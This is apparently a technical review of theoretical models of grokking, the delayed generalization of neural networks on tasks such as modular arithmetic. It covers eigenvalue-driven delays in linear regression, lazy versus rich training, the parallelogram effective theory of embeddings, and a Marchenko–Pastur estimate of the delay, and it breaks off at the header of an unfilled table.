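# Solvable and effective-theory models of grokking

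## Grokking and what it takes to solve a model of it

In grokking, a machine-learning model improves on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, where they trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. Half the equations were used for training and the other half for testing, with each number shown as a bare symbol. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the test half barely rose above chance in the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

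Training on less data sharply lengthened the delay before generalization. Power and colleagues trained on roughly 25–30% of the entries in another table, the products of permutations of five objects, and found that each further 1% cut in data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the training and test curves ran close together, leaving no long delay to explain. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training recipe. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which weight decay is the only cause of late generalization.

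A theory of grokking must account for three facts: an early fit to the training data, a long stretch of poor test performance after it, and a late improvement. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) express these facts using two step counts. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training loss (the error that training reduces) is above some small value, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test loss drops below some larger value. Grokking means that $t_2 - t_1$ is large and that the test loss eventually becomes small. A theorem can establish the first and third facts without the second. One earlier theorem, on clusters of points labelled by the exclusive-or rule, shows that a network overfits after a single step and eventually reaches perfect test accuracy, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not rule out that the improvement begins at step two.

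### What counts as solving a model

Nobody can write down the training curve of a transformer with some 400,000 weights, but theorists can find a smaller problem with the same three facts and solve that instead. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between data points and involve no network. If linear regression can grok, then grokking doesn't require depth, attention or modular arithmetic. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a more general research policy of solving networks without their nonlinear steps first, and adding the nonlinearity back only where the simple version fails. They concede that some phenomena may need it.

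Simplifying a model until it can be solved makes it less realistic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, but also notes that networks simplified until they are linear in their weights learn no features, and that theories built on them often overstate how much data a real network needs. A solved model shows one way a delay can arise, but experiments on the transformer are needed to tell whether its delay arises that way.

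"Solved" also covers results of different strengths. An exact solution holds for the stated model at every moment it describes. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives one for the late stage of training in linear models with momentum and weight decay. A limit theorem holds as some quantity grows without bound, usually the numbers of features and samples, with their ratio fixed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves results of this type and checks them on runs with 400 samples.

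An effective theory is not derived from first principles. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) replace a network's true loss with a simpler one that depends only on its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. They assume that the embeddings evolve according to this simpler loss, which has to be tested against real training runs.

A fitted scaling law is a formula for the delay whose form or constants come from measured runs. The range over which it holds matters as much as how well it fits. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks on modular arithmetic generalize at a weight norm (the overall size of the weights) that varies by only 1–2% across a twofold range of training fractions, but the accompanying effect on the delay carries over only partly to a different task. Range also matters for formulas that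 are derived. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the delay, multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm of how far the weights shrink, is constant. The measured value drifted from 625 to 434 over a tenfold range of weight decay, which is decent agreement for a one-line formula, but the formula applies only within a limited range. No run grokked at a tenth of the lowest weight decay in that range, and only three in ten did at twice the highest.

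A good fit also does not identify the mechanism. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that a delay inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay follows both from models that learn features and from models that cannot learn them.

### Gradient flow, one direction at a time

Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ in steps, each equal to the learning rate $\eta$ times the downhill slope of the loss $L$. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the path of the weights approaches the solution of a differential equation called gradient flow, $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, where time $t$ is the number of steps times $\eta$. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) work through the case of a quadratic loss, which most solvable models of grokking build on.

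Take a teacher, a fixed rule $y = w^* \cdot x$ that produces the labels, and a student $w \cdot x$ that trains to reproduce it. Write $D = w - w^*$ for the student's error. On $n$ training inputs the mean squared error is $D^\top \Sigma D$, where $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is the covariance of the training inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each eigenvalue $\nu_i$ measures how much the training inputs vary along its direction. Gradient flow on half the squared error (the half only tidies the algebra) gives $dD/dt = -\Sigma D$, so the directions never interact:

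$$D_i(t) = D_i(0)\, e^{-\nu_i t}.$$

Two directions are enough for a delay. Let the training inputs have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, let fresh test inputs vary equally in both directions, and start with an error of 1 in each. Then

$$L_{\text{train}} = e^{-2t} + 0.01\,e^{-0.02t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = e^{-2t} + e^{-0.02t}.$$

| Time $t$ | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
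| 5 | 0.0091 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.0037 | 0.37 |
| 230 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The training loss passes 0.01 at $t \approx 3.6$ and the test loss at $t \approx 230$, or after 36 and 2,300 steps with $\eta = 0.1$. The small eigenvalue causes this delay in two ways. The gradient along that direction is weak, so the error there decays slowly, and that error barely counts in the training loss, which is therefore low while half the problem is still unsolved. For strict thresholds, the delay comes to $\ln(1/\nu)/(2\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the small eigenvalue, regardless of the threshold. Having few training samples relative to features produces small eigenvalues even in pure Gaussian noise. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) starts from this case.

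If the second eigenvalue is exactly zero, the training data contain no information about that direction and the test loss stays at 1. Weight decay can lower it. A penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ adds $-\lambda w$ to the flow, so a weight that the data don't affect shrinks at rate $\lambda$. Suppose the teacher has no weight in the second direction, so the student's error there is just its random starting value. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the test loss falls to about 0.01 at $t \approx 2{,}300$, long after the student has fit the training data. The penalty also introduces a slight bias, leaving the student's weight in the first direction about 0.1% short of the teacher's. If the teacher does have weight in the second direction, weight decay cannot recover it, because it only shrinks the student's weight toward zero.

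### Accuracy by an error threshold

Power and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, whereas regression yields a continuous error. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, bridged the two by counting a prediction as correct when its error is below 0.01. Levi and colleagues adopted the device, with a threshold $\epsilon$ on the squared error, and worked out its effect. For Gaussian inputs and a single output, the prediction error is itself Gaussian with variance equal to the loss $L$, so in large samples

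$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon / 2L}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which here gives the share of a bell curve that lies within the threshold. At $L = 100\epsilon$ the accuracy is 8%. It is 68% at $L = \epsilon$ and 95% at $L = \epsilon/4$. A loss that glides down exponentially therefore shows up as an accuracy that sits near zero and then shoots up. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their model is an artifact of the accuracy measure, with no passage from memorization to understanding at the moment of the jump.

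That is right about the suddenness but less so about the lag, which already appears in the losses of the two-direction example before anyone applies a threshold. The example also doesn't reproduce the rise in test loss that was part of the original observation. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, while in the example without weight decay it can only fall.

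### The neural tangent kernel, lazy and rich training

The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, so the covariance of the inputs no longer determines the rates of learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) determines them instead. For inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, $K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$, and it measures how much a small weight update for $x'$ changes the output at $x$.

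The smallest useful example is $f(x) = uvx$, with two weights and one input. Its kernel is $K = (u^2 + v^2)\,x x'$. If the single training input is $x = 1$ and the target slope is $s$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d(uv)}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)\,(s - uv),$$

so the kernel is the speed at which the error closes. Start from $u = v = 10$ and ask for a slope of 101 where the model has 100. The kernel goes from 200 to 202, and to a good approximation the model is linear in its weights throughout. Start instead from $u = v = 0.1$ and ask for 1.01 where the model has 0.01. The required change in slope is the same, but the kernel grows about a hundredfold, and learning begins slowly and then speeds up. Lazy training is the first case, with a nearly fixed NTK, and rich training is the second.

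In the lazy case, everything about eigendirections still applies, with the eigenvalues of the NTK replacing those of the covariance. In the rich case, the rates change during training. A model with one input cannot select among features, but larger networks can. Simon and colleagues show the difference between the lazy and rich cases by re-running a known experiment in which a student with 200 hidden neurons learns from a teacher with three. When a small multiplier scales the student's output, the student's weights grow and cluster around the teacher's directions. When the multiplier is large, the weights hardly move, although the loss still drops. Researchers dispute what "feature learning" means, but Simon and colleagues say it requires at least that the hidden activations for a given input change during training.

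### Notation

From here on, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is weight decay, and $\gamma$ is the dimension ratio, the number of input features divided by the number of training samples. The delay, or grokking time, is the training time between fitting the training data and reaching a chosen level of test performance. Notation varies between papers, so anyone who checks a formula against its source should first check how the source defines its symbols.

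| Work | $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gning and Dohmatob | weight decay | dimension ratio |
| Levi and colleagues | dimension ratio | weight decay |
| Liu and colleagues, *Omnigrok* | – | weight decay |
| Liu and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Grokking* | eigenvalues; the third is the "grokking rate" | – |
| Nam and colleagues | imbalance between layers | with a subscript, how unevenly features grow |

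The meaning of $\epsilon$ also differs between papers. Levi and colleagues use it for an error threshold, while Gning and Dohmatob use it for the strength of the useful signal.

### The competing accounts

Six competing explanations of the delay differ mainly in which quantity is slow. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues attribute the delay to the embeddings, which must form a regular structure before the network can answer unseen questions. Levi and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, keep the features fixed and attribute the delay to slow learning in directions that the training data constrain weakly or not at all. Gning and Dohmatob also identify a critical amount of data. As the number of features approaches the number of samples, the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero and the delay lengthens, even without weight decay.

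*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as late feature learning. A network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones, provided that it starts lazy, its initial NTK matches the task poorly, and the dataset is neither too small nor too large. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that fits the training data quickly and then drifts slowly, while still fitting the data, towards solutions with smaller weights. The last account, from statistical physics, treats grokking as a first-order phase transition in which a second, generalizing state becomes more probable than the first.

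## The effective theory of structured embeddings

When a network does arithmetic on arbitrary symbols, its inputs don't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network has to learn how to arrange the symbols by moving their embeddings during training. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues attribute the delay in generalization to the time this takes.

The toy model has trainable embeddings and a decoder, which is a small trainable network. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$, it adds their embedding vectors $E_a$ and $E_b$ and passes the sum to the decoder, which outputs $\text{Dec}(E_a + E_b)$. The task is ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to $p-1$. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so there are $p(p+1)/2$ different pairs, or 55 for $p = 10$. In the main version, the correct output for an answer $c$ is a fixed random vector $Y_c$. Because $Y_7$ has no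 relation to $Y_6$ or $Y_8$, a decoder that has learned those two outputs still can't infer $Y_7$ from them.

### Parallelograms

Suppose the training set contains (6,8) but not (5,9). If $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs and gives the same answer, which is correct because both pairs sum to 14. The equation makes the four embeddings the corners of a parallelogram, so Liu and colleagues call $(i,j,m,n)$ a parallelogram whenever $E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n$, up to a small numerical tolerance.

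Two short propositions connect parallelograms to the training data. According to the first, if the training loss is zero and two training pairs $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ form a parallelogram, then $i+j = m+n$. Zero training loss means that the decoder gives the right output for both pairs, and equal inputs give equal outputs, so

$$Y_{i+j} = \text{Dec}(E_i+E_j) = \text{Dec}(E_m+E_n) = Y_{m+n}.$$

Different sums have different targets, so two pairs with the same target must have equal sums. Liu and colleagues state this for any parallelogram, but the proof works only if both pairs are in the training set, because zero training loss doesn't guarantee correct outputs for other pairs.

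The second proposition is the converse of the first and also assumes that the decoder is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. If the training loss is zero and two training pairs $(i,j)$ and $(m,n)$ have the same sum, then $\text{Dec}(E_i+E_j) = Y_{i+j} = Y_{m+n} = \text{Dec}(E_m+E_n)$. Because the decoder is injective, $E_i+E_j = E_m+E_n$, so the embeddings of the two pairs form a parallelogram.

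Parallelograms are linear equations, so combining them can give new ones. Adding $E_0+E_4 = E_1+E_3$ to $E_1+E_5 = E_2+E_4$ gives $E_0+E_5 = E_2+E_3$. Training pairs that sum to 4 and 6 therefore constrain the embeddings of pairs that sum to 5.

The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of all correct parallelograms that the embeddings form. For $p = 10$ there are 70 such parallelograms. Embeddings spaced evenly along a line, $E_k = a + kb$, form all of them and have an RQI of 1, while random embeddings almost surely have an RQI of 0.

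### The effective loss and the predicted delay

The second proposition concerns where the embeddings end up, and a theory of the delay also needs their speed. That comes from the simplified loss on the embeddings, which Liu and colleagues call the effective loss:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ell_0}{Z_0}, \qquad \ell_0 = \frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P_0(D)} |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |E_k|^2.$$

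Here $P_0(D)$ contains one parallelogram for every two pairs in the training set $D$ that have the same sum. Each term in the loss acts like a spring between the two pairs' embedding sums. The theory assumes that the embeddings, once shifted to mean zero and rescaled to a fixed spread, follow gradient flow on this loss.

Dividing by $Z_0$ prevents the embeddings from lowering the loss simply by shrinking to zero. It makes the loss unchanged when all the embeddings are scaled by the same factor, so the flow preserves their overall size and $Z_0$ is conserved. Liu and colleagues list the sum $C = \sum_k E_k$ as a second conserved quantity, but their proof drops a term. The full result is $dC/dt = (2\ell_0/Z_0^2)\,C$, so $C$ stays constant only if it starts at zero. The error does not matter here because the normalized embeddings have mean zero.

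Every dimension of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so one dimension is enough. Stack the embeddings into a list $R = (E_0, \dots, E_{p-1})$ and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_0$, divided by $Z_0$. Since $\ell_0$ is quadratic and $Z_0$ is fixed, $H$ is constant, and the flow becomes linear:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -HR.$$

This equation also omits a term that rescales all the embeddings by a common factor to keep $Z_0$ fixed. Their relative positions evolve the same way without it.

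As with the training covariance earlier, each eigenvector of $H$ now evolves on its own, at a rate given by its eigenvalue. Write the eigenvalues in increasing order as $\nu_1 \le \nu_2 \le \nu_3 \le \dots$ The first two are always zero, because shifting all the embeddings, or stretching an evenly spaced line, breaks no parallelogram. The third is the rate at which the most stubborn irregularity fades, and the predicted number of steps is

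$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\nu_3},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the embeddings. If $\nu_3 = 0$, the training data leave some irregularity free to persist and the embeddings never become evenly spaced, however long training runs.

### Adding the numbers 0 to 3

With $p = 4$ there are ten pairs and three possible parallelograms:

$$E_0+E_2 = 2E_1, \qquad E_0+E_3 = E_1+E_2, \qquad E_1+E_3 = 2E_2.$$

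If the training set contains (0,2), (1,1), (1,3) and (2,2), the embeddings must satisfy the first and third equations. The first places the embedding of 1 halfway between those of 0 and 2, and the third places the embedding of 2 halfway between those of 1 and 3, so all four embeddings must be evenly spaced. The second equation then holds too, since it is the sum of the other two.

If the training set contains only (0,3) and (1,2), only the second equation applies, and both the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and the positions 0, 1, 5, 6 satisfy it. The table gives the predictions for one-dimensional embeddings with unit variance (so $Z_0 = 4$) and $\eta = 0.001$.

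| Training pairs | $\nu_3$ | Predicted steps | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3), (1,2) | 0 | never | 2 of 10 |
| (0,2), (1,1), (1,3), (2,2) | 0.5 | 2,000 | 4 of 10 |
| all six of these | 1 | 1,000 | 6 of 10 |

The slowest irregularity in the second row moves 0 and 3 in one direction and 1 and 2 in the other. The pairs that sum to 3 directly counteract this irregularity, so adding them doubles $\nu_3$ and halves the delay without changing the final arrangement.

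The last column follows a rule from Liu and colleagues, who count a pair as correct if it is a training pair or forms a parallelogram with one. In the second row, the embeddings are perfect, with an RQI of 1, yet the model answers no unseen pair correctly. It gives (0,3) and (1,2) the same answer, as it should, but no training pair sums to 3, so training never links that answer to $Y_3$. Adding (0,3) to the training set would make both correct. The model can't infer the answers to (0,0), (0,1), (2,3) and (3,3) from other pairs, because each is the only pair with its sum.

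The $p = 6$ example from Liu and colleagues has the same gap. Seven of the 21 pairs are enough to force even spacing (they count eight, but their list has (2,4) twice), and these seven cover only the sums 2, 4 and 6. By the same rule, the model would get 8 of the 21 pairs right, including only one it had not seen. Perfect generalization therefore requires every sum to occur in the training set, in addition to the unique linear structure that Liu and colleagues write would be enough.

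### The critical training fraction and the measured delay

The theory's clearest prediction is a minimum amount of training data. For $p = 10$ there are ten embeddings, which can always be shifted and stretched together, so even spacing requires eight independent equations. If $k$ training pairs share a sum, they supply $k-1$ equations, so the total is the number of training pairs minus the number of different sums among them. A random set of 22 of the 55 possible pairs (40%) has 13.7 different sums on average and supplies 8.3 equations, just over the eight required. A random set of 16 pairs supplies only 4.7 on average.

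Liu and colleagues computed the probability that a random training set forces even spacing and found that it rises sharply near a training fraction of 0.4. They then trained networks and recorded how many steps each took to exceed an RQI of 0.95. These times also changed abruptly near 0.4, and some runs had not exceeded that RQI by the 10,000-step limit.

This is good evidence that the equations matter, but the value 0.4 is specific to $p = 10$. The number of sums grows in proportion to $p$ while the number of pairs grows as $p^2$, so the critical fraction falls as $p$ rises. For $p = 100$, any 297 of the 5,050 pairs supply at least the required 98 equations. If these are independent, 6% of the data is enough.

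Reaching good test accuracy takes more training data than learning well-structured embeddings. With 22 random training pairs at $p = 10$, about a third of the 33 test pairs have a sum that never occurs in training, so no arrangement of the embeddings can give the right answer for them.

Above the critical fraction, $\nu_3$ rises on average with the amount of data, so the predicted delay shrinks, as the observed delay did in the experiments of Power and colleagues. The measured times to an RQI of 0.95 follow this trend, but only qualitatively, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the gap between the effective loss and the real one. The curve they plot against the measurements is $1/(2\eta\nu_3)$, half the value in their text, which is another reason not to rely on the exact numbers. They also compared the paths of individual embeddings in the theory with those in a trained network, after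 normalizing the network's embeddings. In both, the embeddings became evenly spaced after about $3/(\eta\nu_3)$ steps.

All these times run from the start of training to the appearance of structure. The effective theory has no decoder, so it does not model when the network fits its training data. It predicts when generalization becomes possible, but generalization is delayed only if that fit occurs much earlier.

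Liu and colleagues also varied learning rates and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases: comprehension (quick generalization), grokking, memorization, and confusion, in which the network fails to fit even the training data. They mapped these phases by experiment and did not derive them from the effective theory.

### Putting the decoder back

During the long plateau of a grokking run, the training loss is close to zero and the embeddings form few parallelograms. By the second proposition, the decoder cannot be injective. It must have learned to give the same answer for inputs that are still far apart, which is what memorization means in this model. The assumption of an injective decoder therefore fails during the period that the theory has to explain. The assumed force is also doubtful, because the true loss stops pulling on the embeddings once the network answers every training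 pair correctly, while the effective loss keeps pulling until every required parallelogram has closed.

Liu and colleagues partially derive the effective loss. They take a linear decoder $Ar + b$, where $r$ is the sum of two embeddings, and show that two sums with the same label attract each other with a force proportional to $A^\top A$. If the decoder's learning rate goes to zero and $A^\top A$ starts near the identity matrix, the attraction stays constant and the effective loss follows. The theory thus describes embeddings that move under a nearly frozen decoder. In their experiments with $p = 4$, on training data that should force even spacing, networks formed more parallelograms with an embedding learning rate of 0.01 and a decoder rate of 0.001 than with the two rates swapped, though the effective theory gives the same final arrangement in both cases.

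Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, repair this by letting the decoder learn. They study two embeddings that should receive the same output, which is also the situation of two sums in a parallelogram. In one dimension, let $r$ be half the distance between the two points and $a$ the slope of the decoder near them. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2\eta_A\, a r^2, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta_x\, a^2 r,$$

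where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_x$ are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. The training error is proportional to $ar$, and there are two ways to remove it. The points can merge ($r \to 0$), or the decoder can flatten ($a \to 0$) and give the same answer for two separate points. A conserved quantity decides which happens:

$$C = \frac{a^2}{2\eta_A} - \frac{r^2}{\eta_x}.$$

If $C$ is positive, the points merge. If it is negative, the decoder flattens first. For example, with both learning rates set to 1 and $r = 1$ initially, an initial decoder slope of 2 gives $C = 1$, so the points merge. An initial slope of 1 gives $C = -0.5$, so the points stop at $r \approx 0.71$ with the decoder flat. The training loss goes to zero in both cases, but only merging creates the structure needed for generalization. The equations also allow a long delay, which in the original theory could come only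 from the training data. Late in training, the points approach each other at the rate $2\eta_A\eta_x C$, so merging takes longer the closer $C$ is to zero.

The experiments only partly support this repair. For random starting values, Baek and colleagues derive a probability of merging that depends on the ratio of learning rates $\eta_x/\eta_A$, so the boundary between generalization and memorization should lie at a constant ratio. In their text, however, they report a boundary at a constant product of the two rates, with generalization when the product is below about $10^{-7}$, and count this as agreement. Their runs show that both learning rates matter, but do not confirm the formula.

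Baek and colleagues also estimate the minimum amount of training data by counting bits of information instead of linear equations. Their networks learn yes-or-no relations between 30 items, such as "greater than", so each training example supplies at most one bit. Specifying one ordering of 30 items takes $\log_2 30! \approx 108$ bits, so a network needs at least 108 of the 900 possible examples, or 12%. The networks needed somewhat more, partly because the information in different examples overlaps and partly because a network must also learn from the data that the relation is an ordering.

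A similar two-point theory doesn't depend on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, treat the parts of the network before and after a hidden layer as arbitrary smooth functions. Their equations predict that points with the same label merge when the initial weights are small and stay apart when the weights are large. A 20-layer network behaved this way on the four inputs of the exclusive-or task, but in a two-layer network with small weights, only one of the two same-label pairs merged. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory from two points to larger datasets, which seriously limits its use for arithmetic tables.

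*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) applies the idea to recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. The networks had to report whether a string contained an odd number of ones. They first formed a separate internal state for every training string and merged equivalent states only later, at which point they generalized to strings of any length. Merging required enough data and small enough initial weights. This is the order of events in grokking, and it occurred without weight decay. Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for mergers in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found no clear sign of them in the hidden states, but some in the attention pattern.

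### How much the embeddings explain

Other experiments support the focus on embeddings but show that the rest of the network matters too. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks on modular addition with and without an embedding layer. The network with embeddings generalized late, while training and test accuracy rose together in the network without them. However, the two networks also differed in their input, because the one without embeddings received the numbers themselves and therefore their order. That network failed to generalize on modular multiplication, where order helps less.

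AlquBoj and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the first layer, which multiplies the embeddings by its weights. The gradient of each then depends on the size of the other, as with the weights $u$ and $v$ in the neural tangent kernel example. Raising the learning rate of the embeddings above that of the other weights shortened the delay. The effective theory also predicts this, but it does not include the coupling between embeddings and weights.

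Changing the output layer can remove the delay. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), the output probabilities depend on the Euclidean distance between a hidden vector and a learned centre for each answer. On modular addition, a network with this output layer generalized quickly, without grokking, and its embeddings formed a perfect circle. A standard network without weight decay often failed to generalize. The effective theory makes the same predictions for both networks, because they differ only in the output layer, which the theory leaves out.

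### Where Euclidean distance misleads

A parallelogram requires two sums of embeddings to be equal, but a decoder may ignore some differences between the sums. For example, if the numbers 0 to 11 are placed on a clock face of radius 1, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, 0.87 from the centre. The average of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction, but 0.5 from the centre. Both pairs add up to 4, but they don't form a parallelogram because their averages are different points. A decoder that responds only to direction still gives the right answer for both.

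*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an algorithm of this kind, in which a network averages two embeddings on a circle (a pair of Fourier features) and determines which slice the average falls in. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring distance as the decoder does. That would make the theory more accurate but remove its main simplification, because one would have to know the decoder before writing down the loss.

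RQI also becomes too strict as the number of dimensions grows. Embeddings can be evenly spaced along one dimension and random along the others. The RQI is then close to 0, but a decoder that uses only the evenly spaced dimension can still generalize. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with two-dimensional embeddings and $p = 11$, the network reached 90% test accuracy with an RQI of 0.6. Liu and colleagues also found that measured accuracy on permutations of three objects exceeded the accuracy predicted from parallelograms, and they conclude that some other mechanism must contribute.

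Individual runs can also show structure without generalization, or the reverse. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) describes tensor networks (models built from products of small arrays) that learned a cellular automaton, a rule that updates each cell of a row based on its neighbours. On average over many runs, the features collapsed onto fewer dimensions just before the test error reached zero. But some runs showed clear geometric structure while the test error was still high, and others had a low test error with no visible structure.

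Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, question whether structured embeddings form before generalization. They measured how far a network's predictions violate the symmetries of its task, such as $x + y = y + x$. Across 20 runs per task, networks generalized once the violation fell below a threshold, and the geometric pattern in the embeddings usually became visible only afterwards. They conclude that symmetry drives generalization and that weight decay then makes the geometry more regular.

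This challenges the claim that visible structure comes first more than it challenges the claim about parallelograms. A network that treats unseen pairs consistently with training pairs is already getting many of them right, so the symmetry measure is close to a measure of test accuracy and almost has to track it. The geometry may also exist before it is visible in a plot. Hwang and Park note that it can arise near the end of the symmetry stage and become visible only when the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions.

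Liu and colleagues looked for hidden structure of this kind in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. They projected its initial embeddings onto the dominant directions of the trained embeddings, and much of the final circle was already visible. This is weak evidence of early structure, because with 256 dimensions and only 53 symbols, random vectors can be projected to show any pattern, and the trained embeddings that defined these directions had developed from the initial ones.

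## Linear regression with fixed features

Training a linear-regression student with fixed features changes only the weight on each feature. The student learns no embeddings, so if it still generalizes late, slow representation learning can't be the reason. The simplest remaining explanation, as in the two-direction example, is that the training data constrain some directions in weight space only weakly or not at all.

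Levi and colleagues analyze the weakly constrained case. Xu and colleagues analyze the unconstrained case, in which only weight decay acts on some of the weights. Kim adds momentum and examines which unconstrained directions affect the test loss.

### A student with Gaussian inputs

In the model of Levi and colleagues, each input has $d$ independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, and the training set has $n$ inputs. The teacher and the student are random weight vectors with the same distribution, scaled so that their difference $D$ has a length of about 1 at the start. The labels contain no noise. With $\Sigma$ again the covariance of the training inputs, the two losses are

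$$L_{\text{train}} = D^\top \Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = |D|^2.$$

Fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, so the test loss weights every component of $D$ equally. The training loss weights each component by how much the $n$ training inputs happen to vary in that direction.

Levi and colleagues train on the full squared error, without the factor of one half in the earlier example, so errors decay twice as fast. If $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is small,

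$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\eta\Sigma D, \qquad D(t) = e^{-2\eta\Sigma t}D(0).$$

The rate at which the test loss changes then follows in one line:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dt} = 2D\cdot\frac{dD}{dt} = -4\eta\, D^\top\Sigma D = -4\eta\, L_{\text{train}}.$$

Levi and colleagues use this identity as a step in an appendix, but it nearly explains the delay by itself. The test loss falls at a rate of $4\eta$ times the training loss, so a student that has fit its training data has almost stopped improving on the test data. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$, the training loss is down to 0.00025 and the test loss is still 0.02. The test loss can fall by at most 0.00001 per step, so it needs at least 2,000 more steps to reach zero. In practice it needs far more, because the training loss also keeps falling.

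### The Marchenko–Pastur law and the delay

The length of the delay depends on the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. If the training set were infinite, they would all equal 1. In a finite sample they spread out, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution when $d$ and $n$ are both large and their ratio $\gamma = d/n$ is fixed. For $\gamma < 1$ the density is

$$p(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+ - \nu)(\nu - \nu_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

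between $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and zero elsewhere. With ten samples per feature ($\gamma = 0.1$), the smallest eigenvalue is 0.47. With only slightly more samples than features ($\gamma = 0.9$), it is 0.0026, although the inputs themselves have no weak direction. Chance alone leaves some directions nearly unexplored.

Because $D(0)$ is random, it has about the same squared length along every eigenvector. The losses are therefore averages over the eigenvalues:

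$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \int \nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}\, p(\nu)\, d\nu, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \approx \int e^{-4\eta\nu t}\, p(\nu)\, d\nu.$$

Late in training, only eigenvalues close to $\nu_-$ still contribute. Near that edge, $\nu\,p(\nu) \approx \gamma^{-3/4}\sqrt{\nu - \nu_-}/\pi$, and the first integral becomes

$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{e^{-4\eta\nu_- t}}{16\sqrt{\pi}\,\gamma^{3/4}(\eta t)^{3/2}}.$$

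The second integral lacks the factor $\nu$, which is nearly constant at $\nu_-$, so $L_{\text{test}} \approx L_{\text{train}}/\nu_-$. The test loss has to shrink by a further factor of $\nu_-$ to reach the level that the training loss has already passed. At the decay rate $4\eta\nu_-$, and ignoring the slowly changing power of $t$, this takes

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln(1/\nu_-)}{4\eta\nu_-} = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\gamma}}{2\eta(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}.$$

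This is the delay from the earlier two-direction example, with the smallest eigenvalue now predicted from the amount of data. The delay is zero for unlimited data and grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For $\eta = 0.01$, it is about 720 steps at $\gamma = 0.5$, 56,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 million at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The formula is exact only as the error threshold $\epsilon$ goes to zero. Levi and colleagues derive a correction for larger thresholds, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value in most of their plots, it contains the logarithm of a negative number. Evaluating the two integrals directly gives the times at which each accuracy reaches 95%, which happens when the corresponding loss falls to $\epsilon/4$:

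| $\gamma$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Delay by the formula | 95% training accuracy | 95% test accuracy | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
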